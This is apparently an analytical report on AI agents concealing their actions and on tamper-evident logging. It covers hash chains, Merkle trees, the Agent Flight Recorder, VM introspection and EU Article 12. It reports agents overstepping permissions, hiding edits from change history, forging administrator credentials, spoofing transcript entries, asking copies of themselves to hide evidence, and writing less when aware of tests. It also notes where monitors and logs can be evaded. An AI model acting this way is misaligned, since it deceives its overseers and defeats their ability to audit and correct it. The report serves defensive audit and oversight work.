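The clearest cover-up on record outside the July incident also involves an early version of Mythos Preview. The model found a way to edit files it lacked permission to edit, then took a further step to keep the edits out of the project's change history, the log programmers use to see who changed what. In what appears to be a closer analysis of the same session, Anthropic says the model designed its workaround to disable itself after running. The model added a code comment saying this was to keep later file comparisons clean.

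The comment gives a plausible technical reason, and someone who found only the leftover code might have accepted it. Anthropic concluded otherwise, partly because measurements of the model's internal activity indicated concealment, though those methods have weaknesses. The model had tampered with a log inside the project it was working on, but its developer still had the session transcript, which the model had not altered.

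Anthropic reports that attempts to conceal an action the model seemed to recognise as forbidden made up less than 0.001 per cent of interactions in internal testing. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company found no clear case in the final version. It warns that the rate could be higher where the possibility of a cover-up is more obvious to the model.

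OpenAI's figures for Astra are less specific. OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model, and an AI monitor gave 34 of the results its second-highest severity rating or worse. Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks. The second-highest level includes disabling a monitoring system or disguising an action to get past a security control, but it also includes deleting data without approval. OpenAI describes four Astra cases, all of them overreach, such as using a credential without permission, and does not report the model removing evidence afterwards in any of them.

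None of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in transcripts or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all if someone had applied it. METR counted these incidents before the July attack, in which agents falsified some transcript entries.

### Little sign of longer plans

In almost all of these cases, the agent was hiding a shortcut it had taken on its current task. Anthropic is fairly confident that early Mythos Preview was trying to complete its users' requests, though by unwanted means, and its monitoring found no long-running strategic deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion across companies. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions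 to gain long-term power.

METR also judged that agents could not hide a large group of unauthorised agents from a company that was actively investigating. So the evidence up to early summer 2026 is much stronger for dishonesty within a single session than for agents coordinating a false story across sessions. The July agents did cooperate across runs, but they did so to get past the scorer.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that later training made Mythos Preview more likely to cheat on tasks but modestly less likely to deceive or conceal. Researchers took transcripts that contained misbehaviour, cut them off just before it happened, and had both the finished model and a version with only its initial training on text continue them. The comparison is rough because the initial version is not really built to act as an agent, and the earlier part of the transcript may already have nudged it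 towards misbehaving.

### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

The number of incidents from each company in METR's catalogue mostly reflects who published detailed descriptions, so the counts don't show which company's systems misbehave most. Of the 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 that involve Mythos Preview, while only 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. METR used an AI agent to search public documents for incidents with enough detail to include, and added 2 that companies had shared anonymously. The remaining 18 come from METR's own evaluations, where it chose the most interesting examples from more than 100 successful cheats. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

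Even a complete list of everything that a company caught would not give the rate of concealment. The number caught depends on three quantities:

detected cases = number of runs × share of runs with concealment × chance of detecting it

A company knows how many runs its monitoring flags and how many runs there are in total, but it rarely knows what share of cover-ups the monitoring catches. Suppose it flags one run in a million. If the monitoring catches nine out of ten cover-ups, the true rate is about 1.1 in a million, but if it catches one in a thousand, the true rate is 1,000 in a million, or 0.1 per cent. The company can't tell these situations apart from the flags alone. The most skilful concealment is also the least likely to be detected, so the cases that people can study are probably clumsier than the ones they miss.

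Some evidence suggests that detection is patchy. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours and missed the worst behaviour, which emerged only later in monitored use. A METR researcher who played a misbehaving model while working inside Anthropic could disable or fool existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would be closer to monitoring a model that has to reason in writing.

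A fall in the number of detected cases could mean that models misbehave less or that they hide it better. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI also told METR about incidents of misbehaviour, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR does not say how many attempts there were or whether any succeeded. It still found the overall picture somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour was overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to evade detection.

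METR published this under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that Apollo had found Sol mentioned being tested much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. That could mean that Sol noticed tests less often, or that it noticed them and did not write it down, in which case it was less open than its cheating made it look.

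GPT-6 Astra is the kind of later model METR had in mind. It received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but the monitor based its flags partly on the model's chain of thought, where OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of Apollo's samples. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

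Some of the improvement is harder to dismiss. A tester can check a data label against the correct one without reading any reasoning, and the drop from 36 per cent to 0.17 per cent is very large. When OpenAI took away Astra's search tool and gave it a task that needed it, Astra was ten times less likely than Sol to leave the missing tool out of its final message. A tester can check that directly too. Astra is probably more honest than Sol in situations like these. Nobody knows how often it conceals something in ordinary work, because testers don't have a comparable set of correct answers to check against.

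## Can a log show that it has been altered?

Editing an ordinary log file leaves no sign in the text, and many agents keep only this kind of log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed open-source agents that run on a user's own computer and found that most write their log to a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The paper also reports attempts to tamper with the logs of four widely used agents, generally in the recommended default set-up. The attempts succeeded with OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but not with Nanobot. The attacker in these tests was an outsider who sent messages to the agent, so the results don't show whether agents edit their logs unprompted, but they suggest that little would stop an agent that tried.

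Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the runtime, the program that runs the agent, be able to write to the log. They also recommend storage that is either append-only, so that people can add entries but not change old ones, or tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect changes even if nobody could prevent them. Cryptographers have worked on tamper-evident logs since the 1990s, and recent designs for AI agents reuse most of that work.

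### Chaining the entries

A cryptographic hash function turns a file or message of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the input, or to find two different inputs with the same hash.

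A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to all the entries before it. The hash stored beside entry number i is

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

where H is the hash function and h_(i−1) is the hash beside the previous entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value instead. Since h_4 depends on h_3, which depends on h_2, and so on, the latest hash depends on the whole log.

Suppose an agent's log has four entries, and someone later changes the second from "agent deletes the customer table" to "agent reads the customer table". The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

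| Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent opens the project | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. Agent deletes (or "reads") the customer table | b207 | 94d1 |
| 3. Agent runs the tests | 71ce | 0c63 |
| 4. Agent reports that the work is finished | e58d | aa18 |

If the forger changes only the text of entry 2, a reader who hashes the new text together with entry 1's hash, 3f9a, gets 94d1, which doesn't match the b207 stored in the log. If the forger also replaces b207 with 94d1, the mismatch appears at entry 3 instead, because its stored hash was computed using b207.

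But the formula is public, so a forger with write access can recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards. The right-hand column shows the result, with every link correct. A hash chain stored entirely on a machine the forger controls therefore reveals tampering only if the forger fails to recalculate the hashes correctly.

An outside copy of the latest hash exposes the forgery. If another machine received e58d before the change, that hash won't match aa18, the one at the end of the forged log. To avoid detection, the forger would have to find a false history that also hashes to e58d, which nobody knows how to do. The other machine only has to store the 32-byte hash and never needs to read the log.

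Outside copies of the hashes can't protect entries added after the last copy was sent. With a single copy, the investigator can tell only that something in the first four entries has changed. Finding where the alteration begins requires earlier copies. If the outside copy of h_1 matches and the copy of h_2 does not, the alteration begins at entry 2. Hashes can't restore the original wording, so the investigator can recover it only if someone saved the text.

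### Erasing the old keys

Some machines cannot send out a hash every few seconds. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log for a machine that contacts a trusted computer only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank. Schneier and Kelsey designed the log to have forward integrity, a property that Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee had described in 1997. It means that an intruder who takes over the machine cannot rewrite entries made before the takeover without someone noticing.

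Their log combines a hash chain with a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. The trusted computer and the logging machine start with the same secret key, A_1. The machine writes entry 1, tags its chain hash using A_1, computes the next key as A_2 = H(A_1), and permanently erases A_1. It repeats these steps for each later entry, using the new key.

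An intruder who takes over after entry 4 finds only one key on the machine, A_5. Forging entry 2 requires a tag made with A_2, and computing A_2 from A_5 would require reversing the hash function. The trusted computer still has A_1, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. If the intruder breaks in just before the machine erases a key, they can forge the newest entry but not the earlier ones.

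The intruder can still delete entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent this, and that preventing it requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. The trusted computer can detect the missing entries only when it next checks the log.

Forward integrity also can't protect anything written after the break-in, because from then on the intruder controls what the machine records. A careful intruder might leave the old entries alone and continue the log as though nothing had happened, or record a fake attack hours after the real one. An investigator who relies on forward integrity therefore needs to know when the intruder took control, which may not be clear from the log.

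The scheme also has a weakness in disputes between an AI developer and outsiders, because whoever holds A_1 can compute every key and could forge the whole log. If the developer is the trusted party, the scheme protects the log against tampering by the developer's agents but not by the developer itself.

### Merkle trees

Later designs account for the possibility that the log's operator might cheat. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) points out that an operator might gain from omitting an entry, or from recording one today and removing it tomorrow. Readers must be able to check such a log without the operator's secret keys, and preferably without downloading all of it.

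To check that an old entry belongs to a plain hash chain ending in a known hash, a reader needs every later entry or its hash. If 1,200 agents make 1,000 tool calls each, the log has 1.2 million entries, and checking one at random takes about 600,000 hashes on average, or 19 megabytes.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes in pairs instead. With four entries, the log keeper hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d, hashes the pairs to get H(a, b) and H(c, d), and then hashes those two together. The result, called the root, depends on every entry. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the keeper supplies d and H(a, b), which make up an inclusion proof. The reader hashes the entry to get c, hashes c with d to get H(c, d), hashes H(a, b) with H(c, d), and checks that the result matches the root.

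An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each additional level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries and twenty-one hold 2,097,152, so a proof for a log of 1.2 million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The reader also needs to know that entries have only been added to the log since the last visit, and a consistency proof shows this. Suppose the log had two entries when the reader first saw it, with the root H(a, b), and now has four. The keeper supplies H(c, d). The reader combines the old root with H(c, d) and should get the new root. If the keeper has since changed either of the first two entries, this will not give the new root, and the keeper cannot find another value to supply that will. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the number grows very slowly with the size of the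 log.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log of this type that was run on 80 million events from a real system log. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes of data, compared with as much as 800 megabytes for a hash chain. One processor core handled 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

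If a log is stored as a tree, an investigator can check that a list of search results is complete. The log marks certain entries as important when they arrive, and also marks every branch that contains one. An investigator could then ask for every entry marked as a deletion and check that the log keeper had not left any out. This works only for events that someone recorded and marked correctly.

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates browsers use to confirm they have reached the real website. According to *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for the actions of AI agents, Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates.

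### Missing endings and conflicting copies

Cutting off the end of a chain is easier than changing the middle. If the forger deletes entry 4 from the example, the first three entries and their hashes still form a valid chain. An outside copy of h_4 exposes the cut. So does the closing record that Schneier and Kelsey require, which the machine tags with the current key before erasing that key. An intruder who cuts the log short can't produce a valid closing record at the earlier point, because the key for that point no longer exists. But if a log stops without a closing record, someone could have cut it or the machine could have lost power. The investigators of SilkAir 185 could not settle the same question about the plane's voice recorder.

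An operator can also keep two versions of a log. It could show a regulator a version in which the agent only read the customer table, and show the customer a version in which the agent deleted that table. Both versions would pass every internal check, so neither reader could detect the fraud alone. But if they compared roots for the same number of entries, they would see that the operator had signed two different ones.

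Crosby and Wallach therefore require that people who add entries pass on the signed roots they receive, so that at least one honest auditor sees them and demands consistency proofs. The operator can instead publish each root where everybody sees the same value, for example in a newspaper. They stress that auditing is essential, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can freely change the entries behind it.

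An outside witness is a party that stores or countersigns the latest root on behalf of everyone else. Schneier and Kelsey propose a scheme in which two machines do this for each other. Each regularly writes the other's latest hash into its own log, so someone who wants to rewrite one log has to rewrite the other as well. The witness needs to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the same organisation as the agent may be tamper-evident, but its readers still have to trust that organisation.

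### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner combined these methods in a recorder for AI agents, described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026). They designed it for cases such as an agent deleting a live database, and they cite the Replit deletion that Jason Lemkin reported.

The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores the action the agent proposed separately from the command that ran. It also stores the result, the rules a safety check applied, any human approval, the documents the agent consulted, the software versions, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the chain of thought, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

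Each event contains the hash of the previous event. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree from them and hashes its root together with the previous batch's result. It posts the new 32-byte value to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and no single company can rewrite. The events stay off the blockchain in encrypted form. The operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

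The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and added the protections one at a time.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | Roots also posted outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Producing a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

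The chain missed changes to the last event because this design stores each event's hash in the next event. But the 90 per cent figure makes the chain look stronger than it is. The simulated edits evidently left the later hashes unchanged, since a forger who recalculated them would have produced a valid second history. The bottom row shows that case, in which only the outside copies helped. An agent with full control of the machine would have good reason to recalculate the hashes.

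In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the protection added only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. They write that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but their measurements show that these totals include plain logging. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare the blockchain transaction, which a working system could do in the background. Most of the tests used invented workloads, but a replay of 38 events from real programming agents showed the same pattern.

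Posting the roots would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These are projections based on measurements from a test network and assumed prices. Smaller batches cost more to post but leave less of the log open to rewriting. At one event per second, an intruder can rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the log if each batch contains 100 events. Batches of 10 reduce that to 10 seconds but raise the projected cost on the cheaper network to $22.95 per 100,000 events.

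Most investigations may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits. They say a shared transparency log or a timestamping authority (a service that signs the time at which it received a hash) may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who already agree on an auditor, though they did not test those alternatives. A blockchain is most useful when the parties could not agree beforehand on anyone to trust, but an AI company and a government safety institute could presumably agree on a timestamping service.

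The researchers acknowledge that the recorder misses actions that bypass it and messages that agents exchange through other channels. Nobody can tell from the log alone that someone suppressed an event within a batch, and the recorder cannot make entries trustworthy once an intruder has full control of the machine. If the operator loses the stored events, the value on the blockchain proves only that a log existed. An operator can also delay posting that value to gain time to edit the log, so somebody has to watch for late postings.

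### An unaltered record can still be false

All of these methods prove that an entry has not changed since it was recorded, but not that it was true at the time. If an agent passes a false tool output to the recorder, the recorder will hash and seal it as it would a real one, and every later check will succeed. The spoofed tool calls of July 2026 would have passed these checks because the entries were already false when they entered the transcript.

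A log also cannot show that an action was left out of it. If the recorder had not logged the agent's deletion of the customer table in the four-entry example, the log would contain three entries and its chain would still verify. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this. An unlogged action changes neither the signed entries nor the outside copies of their hashes, so both still verify, and neither can establish that the agent broke no rules.

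It also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness (the software running the agent) kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, because it has nothing to compare a false entry with. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28, but these planted cases cannot show how well such a log would work against an agent that knew about it and tried to get around it.

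*Mandato* (2026) describes an agent log with a hash chain and timestamped Merkle roots, and states that an auditor can verify its "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". Completeness here can only refer to the entries that reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a very similar design more accurately, explicitly excluding completeness from their goals.

Investigators can use a sealed log to prove a violation much more easily than to rule one out. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a single authenticated entry, together with a full list of what the agent had permission to do, can prove a violation. To rule one out, investigators need independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

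Sealing is still worth the small effort because it forces a dishonest agent to lie early. Once an entry is sealed and its hash is stored elsewhere, the agent cannot adjust the entry to fit what investigators discover later, and any contradiction between entries stays in the log. A well-protected log would expose the kind of removal that many of the July agents wanted, and would preserve the record of preparations for a spoof.

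The outside investigators might also have used such a log to find out whether anyone edited the agents' message board before OpenAI copied it. They could have tested whether the older messages were intact if the software store had chained its upload records and another system had kept the latest hash from before agents gained administrator rights over the store's machines.

### What EU law requires

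Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system once it is in use.

Article 12 does not require logs to show whether they have been altered. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require a blockchain or any other cryptographic protection, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* adds that it doesn't specify which records, or whose, would settle a dispute about what a system did. A provider could apparently satisfy the text of the article alone by keeping the sort of plain file that Pirch and colleagues managed to tamper with. Technical standards may require more, but as of July the EU's standards committee had not yet published the ones that will set out how providers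 can comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

The duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields the Act lists as high-risk (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The listed fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that tests hacking skills inside its developer's company doesn't obviously fall under any of them, so Article 12 might not have covered the July agents even if it had already applied.

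## Where must records be kept so that the system cannot reach them?

Sealing a log protects only the entries the recording machine wrote, and an agent that controls that machine can make it record false ones. Investigators therefore need to know the trust boundary, the line between what the system under investigation could change and what it could not.

The agent in the earlier example, which deletes a customer table, works inside a container and sends its commands to a database on another machine. It can edit any file in the container, including a log kept there. The database also logs deletions, and the agent's password lets it change tables but not that log. If the agent later finds the database administrator's password in a configuration file, it can edit the database log too. An investigator who reads that log has to work out when the agent got the administrator's password, because only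 copies made before then are safe from the agent.

### Six places to make a record

An agent's command passes through several machines, and each could record it. The model server generates the model's text. The tool host extracts the tool calls from that text, has them run in the container and returns the output. The container often sits inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. Traffic to the outside world leaves through a gateway at the network edge.

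| Recording point | What it records | What it misses | Whose compromise would corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the container | Commands, files and running programs in detail | Anything the agent removes or disables | The agent's own container |
| Tool host | Each command requested and the output returned | Programs that keep running in the background | The tool host, or the software that runs the commands for it |
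| Virtual-machine layer | Memory, disk and devices of the whole simulated computer | The purpose of what happens there, and events on other machines | The program that runs the virtual machines, or its administrator |
| Network edge | Time, destination and size of each connection | Activity inside machines, encrypted content, and the true sender if traffic goes through a shared service | The gateway or its administrator |
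| Model server | Everything the model reads and writes | Whether the tool output it read was true | The developer's systems for running models |
| Third parties | Whatever reached their systems | Everything that did not | The third party, or for some records the account the agent used there |

The model server is the best place to record what information the agent had, because all text reaches the model through it. But if someone falsifies a tool's output before it reaches the server, the server will record the false version. Investigators could catch this by comparing the server's record with a log of the programs that ran, kept at the virtual-machine layer.

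A copy made at the model server might also have saved some of the evidence lost in July, when container resets erased recent activity from the transcripts. If the server had written text to separate storage as the model produced it, resetting a container should not have affected that copy.

### Watching a virtual machine from outside

In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Stanford computer scientists Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum proposed monitoring a machine from outside it. Security software running on a machine can observe its activity in detail, but an intruder who takes over the machine can switch the software off. A monitor on the network is harder to attack but cannot observe what programs are doing.

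Virtual machine introspection puts the monitor outside the virtual machine it watches. The monitor reads the machine's memory and disk through the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and divides the physical hardware among them. An intruder who fully controls the watched machine still has to break out of it to reach the monitor.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum built a prototype called Livewire. One of its checks compared the watched machine's own list of running programs with a list that Livewire built from the machine's memory. If a program was in memory but missing from the machine's own list, something was hiding it. A similar check could compare the command in an agent's transcript with the program that actually started.

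The main difficulty, known as the semantic gap, is that the hypervisor has access to bytes, not to programs or files. To interpret a stretch of memory as "program 412 is deleting the customer table", the monitor needs a description of how that version of the operating system arranges its internal tables, and an update can change the arrangement. Livewire got this description from a tool that programmers used to analyse crashed Linux machines. The monitor also depends on the operating system keeping to the expected arrangement. An intruder who controls the operating system may be able to change it, so the monitor can misinterpret bytes that are genuine.

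### Write-once storage, separate credentials and attestation

Write-once storage lets data be added but not changed or deleted, either permanently or until a set date. Some discs and tapes enforce this physically. Cloud companies offer a version enforced by software, which is only as strong as the rules about who can shorten the retention period or close the account. In both cases, the record must reach the storage before the AI system can alter it.

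Separate credentials are meant to prevent a break-in to the agent's environment from also giving access to the log store. The recording machine needs only a credential that can add entries but not delete them. The people or programs that administer the agents' machines should have no rights over the log store. This separation fails if someone keeps both sets of keys in one place. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included the monitoring tool's sensor credentials and master keys for Artifactory, the software store.

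Giving each agent its own credential also helps investigators tell agents apart. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for Artifactory. When agents share a credential, the store's log may show an upload but not which agent made it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads when it rebuilt the store in early July.

Remote attestation lets one computer check what software another one started with. The machine being checked contains a security chip with a secret signing key. Before each program in the start-up sequence runs, the machine hashes it and passes the hash to the chip, which updates a stored value:

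new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

This is the same chaining that protects a log, so changing any program changes the final value. The other computer sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the value, and the other computer compares the value with the expected one. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.

Attestation assumes that the manufacturer built the chip properly, that nobody has extracted its key, and that the checker knows the right value. It also shows only what the machine loaded at start-up. The July agents exploited previously unknown flaws in genuine Artifactory software, so a start-up check could have passed while they controlled the store. Attestation would be more useful for showing that a recorder started with the approved software, particularly to a regulator who doesn't want to rely on the developer's word.

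### What the July agents could reach

| Record | Within the agents' reach? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logs inside containers | Yes | Agents edited and deleted them, without affecting the transcripts |
| New tool-call entries in transcripts | Yes, from 9 July | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries |
| Existing transcript entries | Not directly, as far as anyone found up to 13 July | Container resets erased some, but no agent is known to have caused one deliberately |
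| Message board | Yes; administrator rights over the store from 13 July | No known successful edit or deletion |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Possibly, from the afternoon of 19 July | No reported tampering |
| Logs on an outside sandbox the agents took over | Probably, from 9 July | No reported tampering |
| Copies that outsiders made of public files | No | None |

Storing records out of agents' reach is not enough if agents can falsify the data before it is stored. OpenAI kept the transcripts somewhere the agents could not edit, but part of the software that ran the tool calls was in the virtual machine around each container. Agents that broke out of their containers could replace that part, and the false output was then saved to the protected transcript as usual. Safer storage would not have helped, but a recorder below the virtual machine might have exposed the spoofed tool calls.

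The agents could reach the message board from the start because it was made of entries in a store that any agent could write to. Ordinary users apparently could not change older messages, but that protection weakened well before 19 July, the date that Wijk and colleagues stress. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents ran code inside the store and forged an administrator credential at 08:46 UTC on 13 July. Half an hour later, they used it to list the store's users and permissions. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so agents may have been able to alter older messages for almost a week.

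Wijk and colleagues knew that agents had gained administrator credentials by 13 July, but they were not sure whether the agents had used the credentials for anything else, and they had no transcripts for the days after. The copy of the board is still good evidence that agents sent the messages in it, because the investigators could match most of them to transcripts. It is weaker evidence that there were no other messages, especially from 14 to 19 July.

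At 17:11 UTC on 19 July, somebody deleted computing units and storage volumes that agents had created in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI does not say in its timeline who did it. Staff may have deleted them as part of their response, though they began stopping the runs only at 17:37. If agents did it, they removed some of the traces of their own break-in, whatever their reason.

The security alert that led OpenAI to the agents is easier to trust, because the monitoring tool raised it at 12:03 UTC that day, before the agents read the sensor credentials at 14:43. OpenAI does not explain what those credentials would have allowed the agents to do, so it is hard to say how far to trust the tool's later records.

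People can destroy evidence too. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI described deleting the agents' earlier messages after the outage of 4 July. OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that switching to a new store had erased the messages. In its own report, OpenAI said that staff preserved the old store's storage, so a copy may still exist. Responders have good reasons to wipe a compromised machine quickly, but they need to copy it first.

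### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

On 20 July OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating what looked like two incidents. OpenAI's staff had examined a file that agents had left on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Through that file they found an account that agents had used to store stolen data and tools. The account also contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It also reported that its investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's software store and the same Organization 1 account.

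Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and the password for the Organization 1 account had also leaked publicly, so another attacker could have found them. The network name is harder to explain as a coincidence because it pointed to a particular machine at OpenAI. The three matches together, in records that two companies had kept separately, left little doubt.

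### Hugging Face's 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions, in about 6,280 groups, that the attackers took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a threat-intelligence team, says that the reconstruction also drew on Hugging Face's own logs.

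The sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and agents had full control inside it. Much of the most detailed public account of the attack therefore seems to rest on logs that the agents could have edited. No one has reported such edits, and Hugging Face had other records to compare the logs with, but some of those records probably came from machines that agents had also broken into.

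OpenAI's timeline offers another check on Hugging Face's reconstruction, and comparing the two reveals a discrepancy in when the activity started. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins in the outside sandbox at 02:28 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first time agents ran code there to 08:30. The earlier actions may have been probing before the successful break-in, or the two companies may define the start differently.

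SC Media's article adds evidence that neither company produced. The team's automatic monitoring had found two public Hugging Face repositories where agents were leaving files for one another. It listed 544 items and retrieved 510. The agents could perhaps have deleted the repositories, but not the team's copies. The last upload was at 01:38 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues had worked out from the transcripts, which the team had no access to, that a large share of the agents stopped at around 01:30 that night, so the two sources agree to within minutes.

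Public services kept other traces. In September, researchers from the AI safety group Palisade Research and several other organisations published an investigation based entirely on public information. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work, among other previously unknown behaviour.

### Tracing messages back to transcripts

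Wijk and colleagues used the message board to check whether any agents were missing from their transcripts. If the set included every relevant transcript, each message's author should appear in it.

Their first attempt, in early August, showed that the set of transcripts was badly incomplete. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, but they could trace only 3 of those 15 to an author in the roughly 285 transcripts they had. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced 6. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, found about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of those. The true share was probably a little higher, because the search had missed some authors. After this check, OpenAI supplied the fuller set.

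In the final test, an analysis agent searched the full set to find which agent had sent each of 100 messages dated between 7 and 13 July. For 93 messages, it found the exact tool call that sent them. For 6 more, it found the agent probably responsible but not the tool call, and for 1 it found neither. Some of the 6 were sent up to three and a half hours after the agent's transcript broke off. Others were sent during a period that a container reset had erased. In one such case, the agent had noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

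Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it. Those conclusions are reasonable, but 100 messages is a small sample. They found an author for 99 of the messages and the exact action for 93, which gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 95 to almost 100 per cent and about 86 to 97 per cent.

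The test can reveal a missing transcript but not a missing message, because investigators cannot sample a message that an agent has deleted from the board. To look for deletions, they would have to start from the transcripts and check that every message an agent sent is still on the board. Wijk and colleagues compiled a list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts for another purpose, but it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post, so a listed message that is missing from the board was not necessarily deleted.

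### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI now argues that companies should assume agents may attack "the control environment itself" and should protect each thing that matters with several independent controls. An agent would then have to defeat all of them at once. The same reasoning applies to evidence. If there are several independent records, an agent that falsified one would also have to make the others agree with it.

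OpenAI says high-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster. Workloads should not be able to change their own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services such as the software store, which had given agents a way round the earlier limits.

OpenAI is setting a common minimum for monitoring access rights, network traffic and administrative actions across its research systems. It is adding sensors on the host machines to detect programs that gain rights they should not have, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm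 within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after it knew what to look for. OpenAI lists the measures under "Changes made" but describes several as still in development.

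The plan should help OpenAI notice an attack and limit its spread, but it does much less to preserve evidence for outsiders. It does not mention write-once storage, remote attestation or copies of logs held by another organisation. Records from the new host sensors could expose a spoofed tool call, but only if agents that take over the host cannot change what the sensors have already reported.

### Privacy, volume and delay

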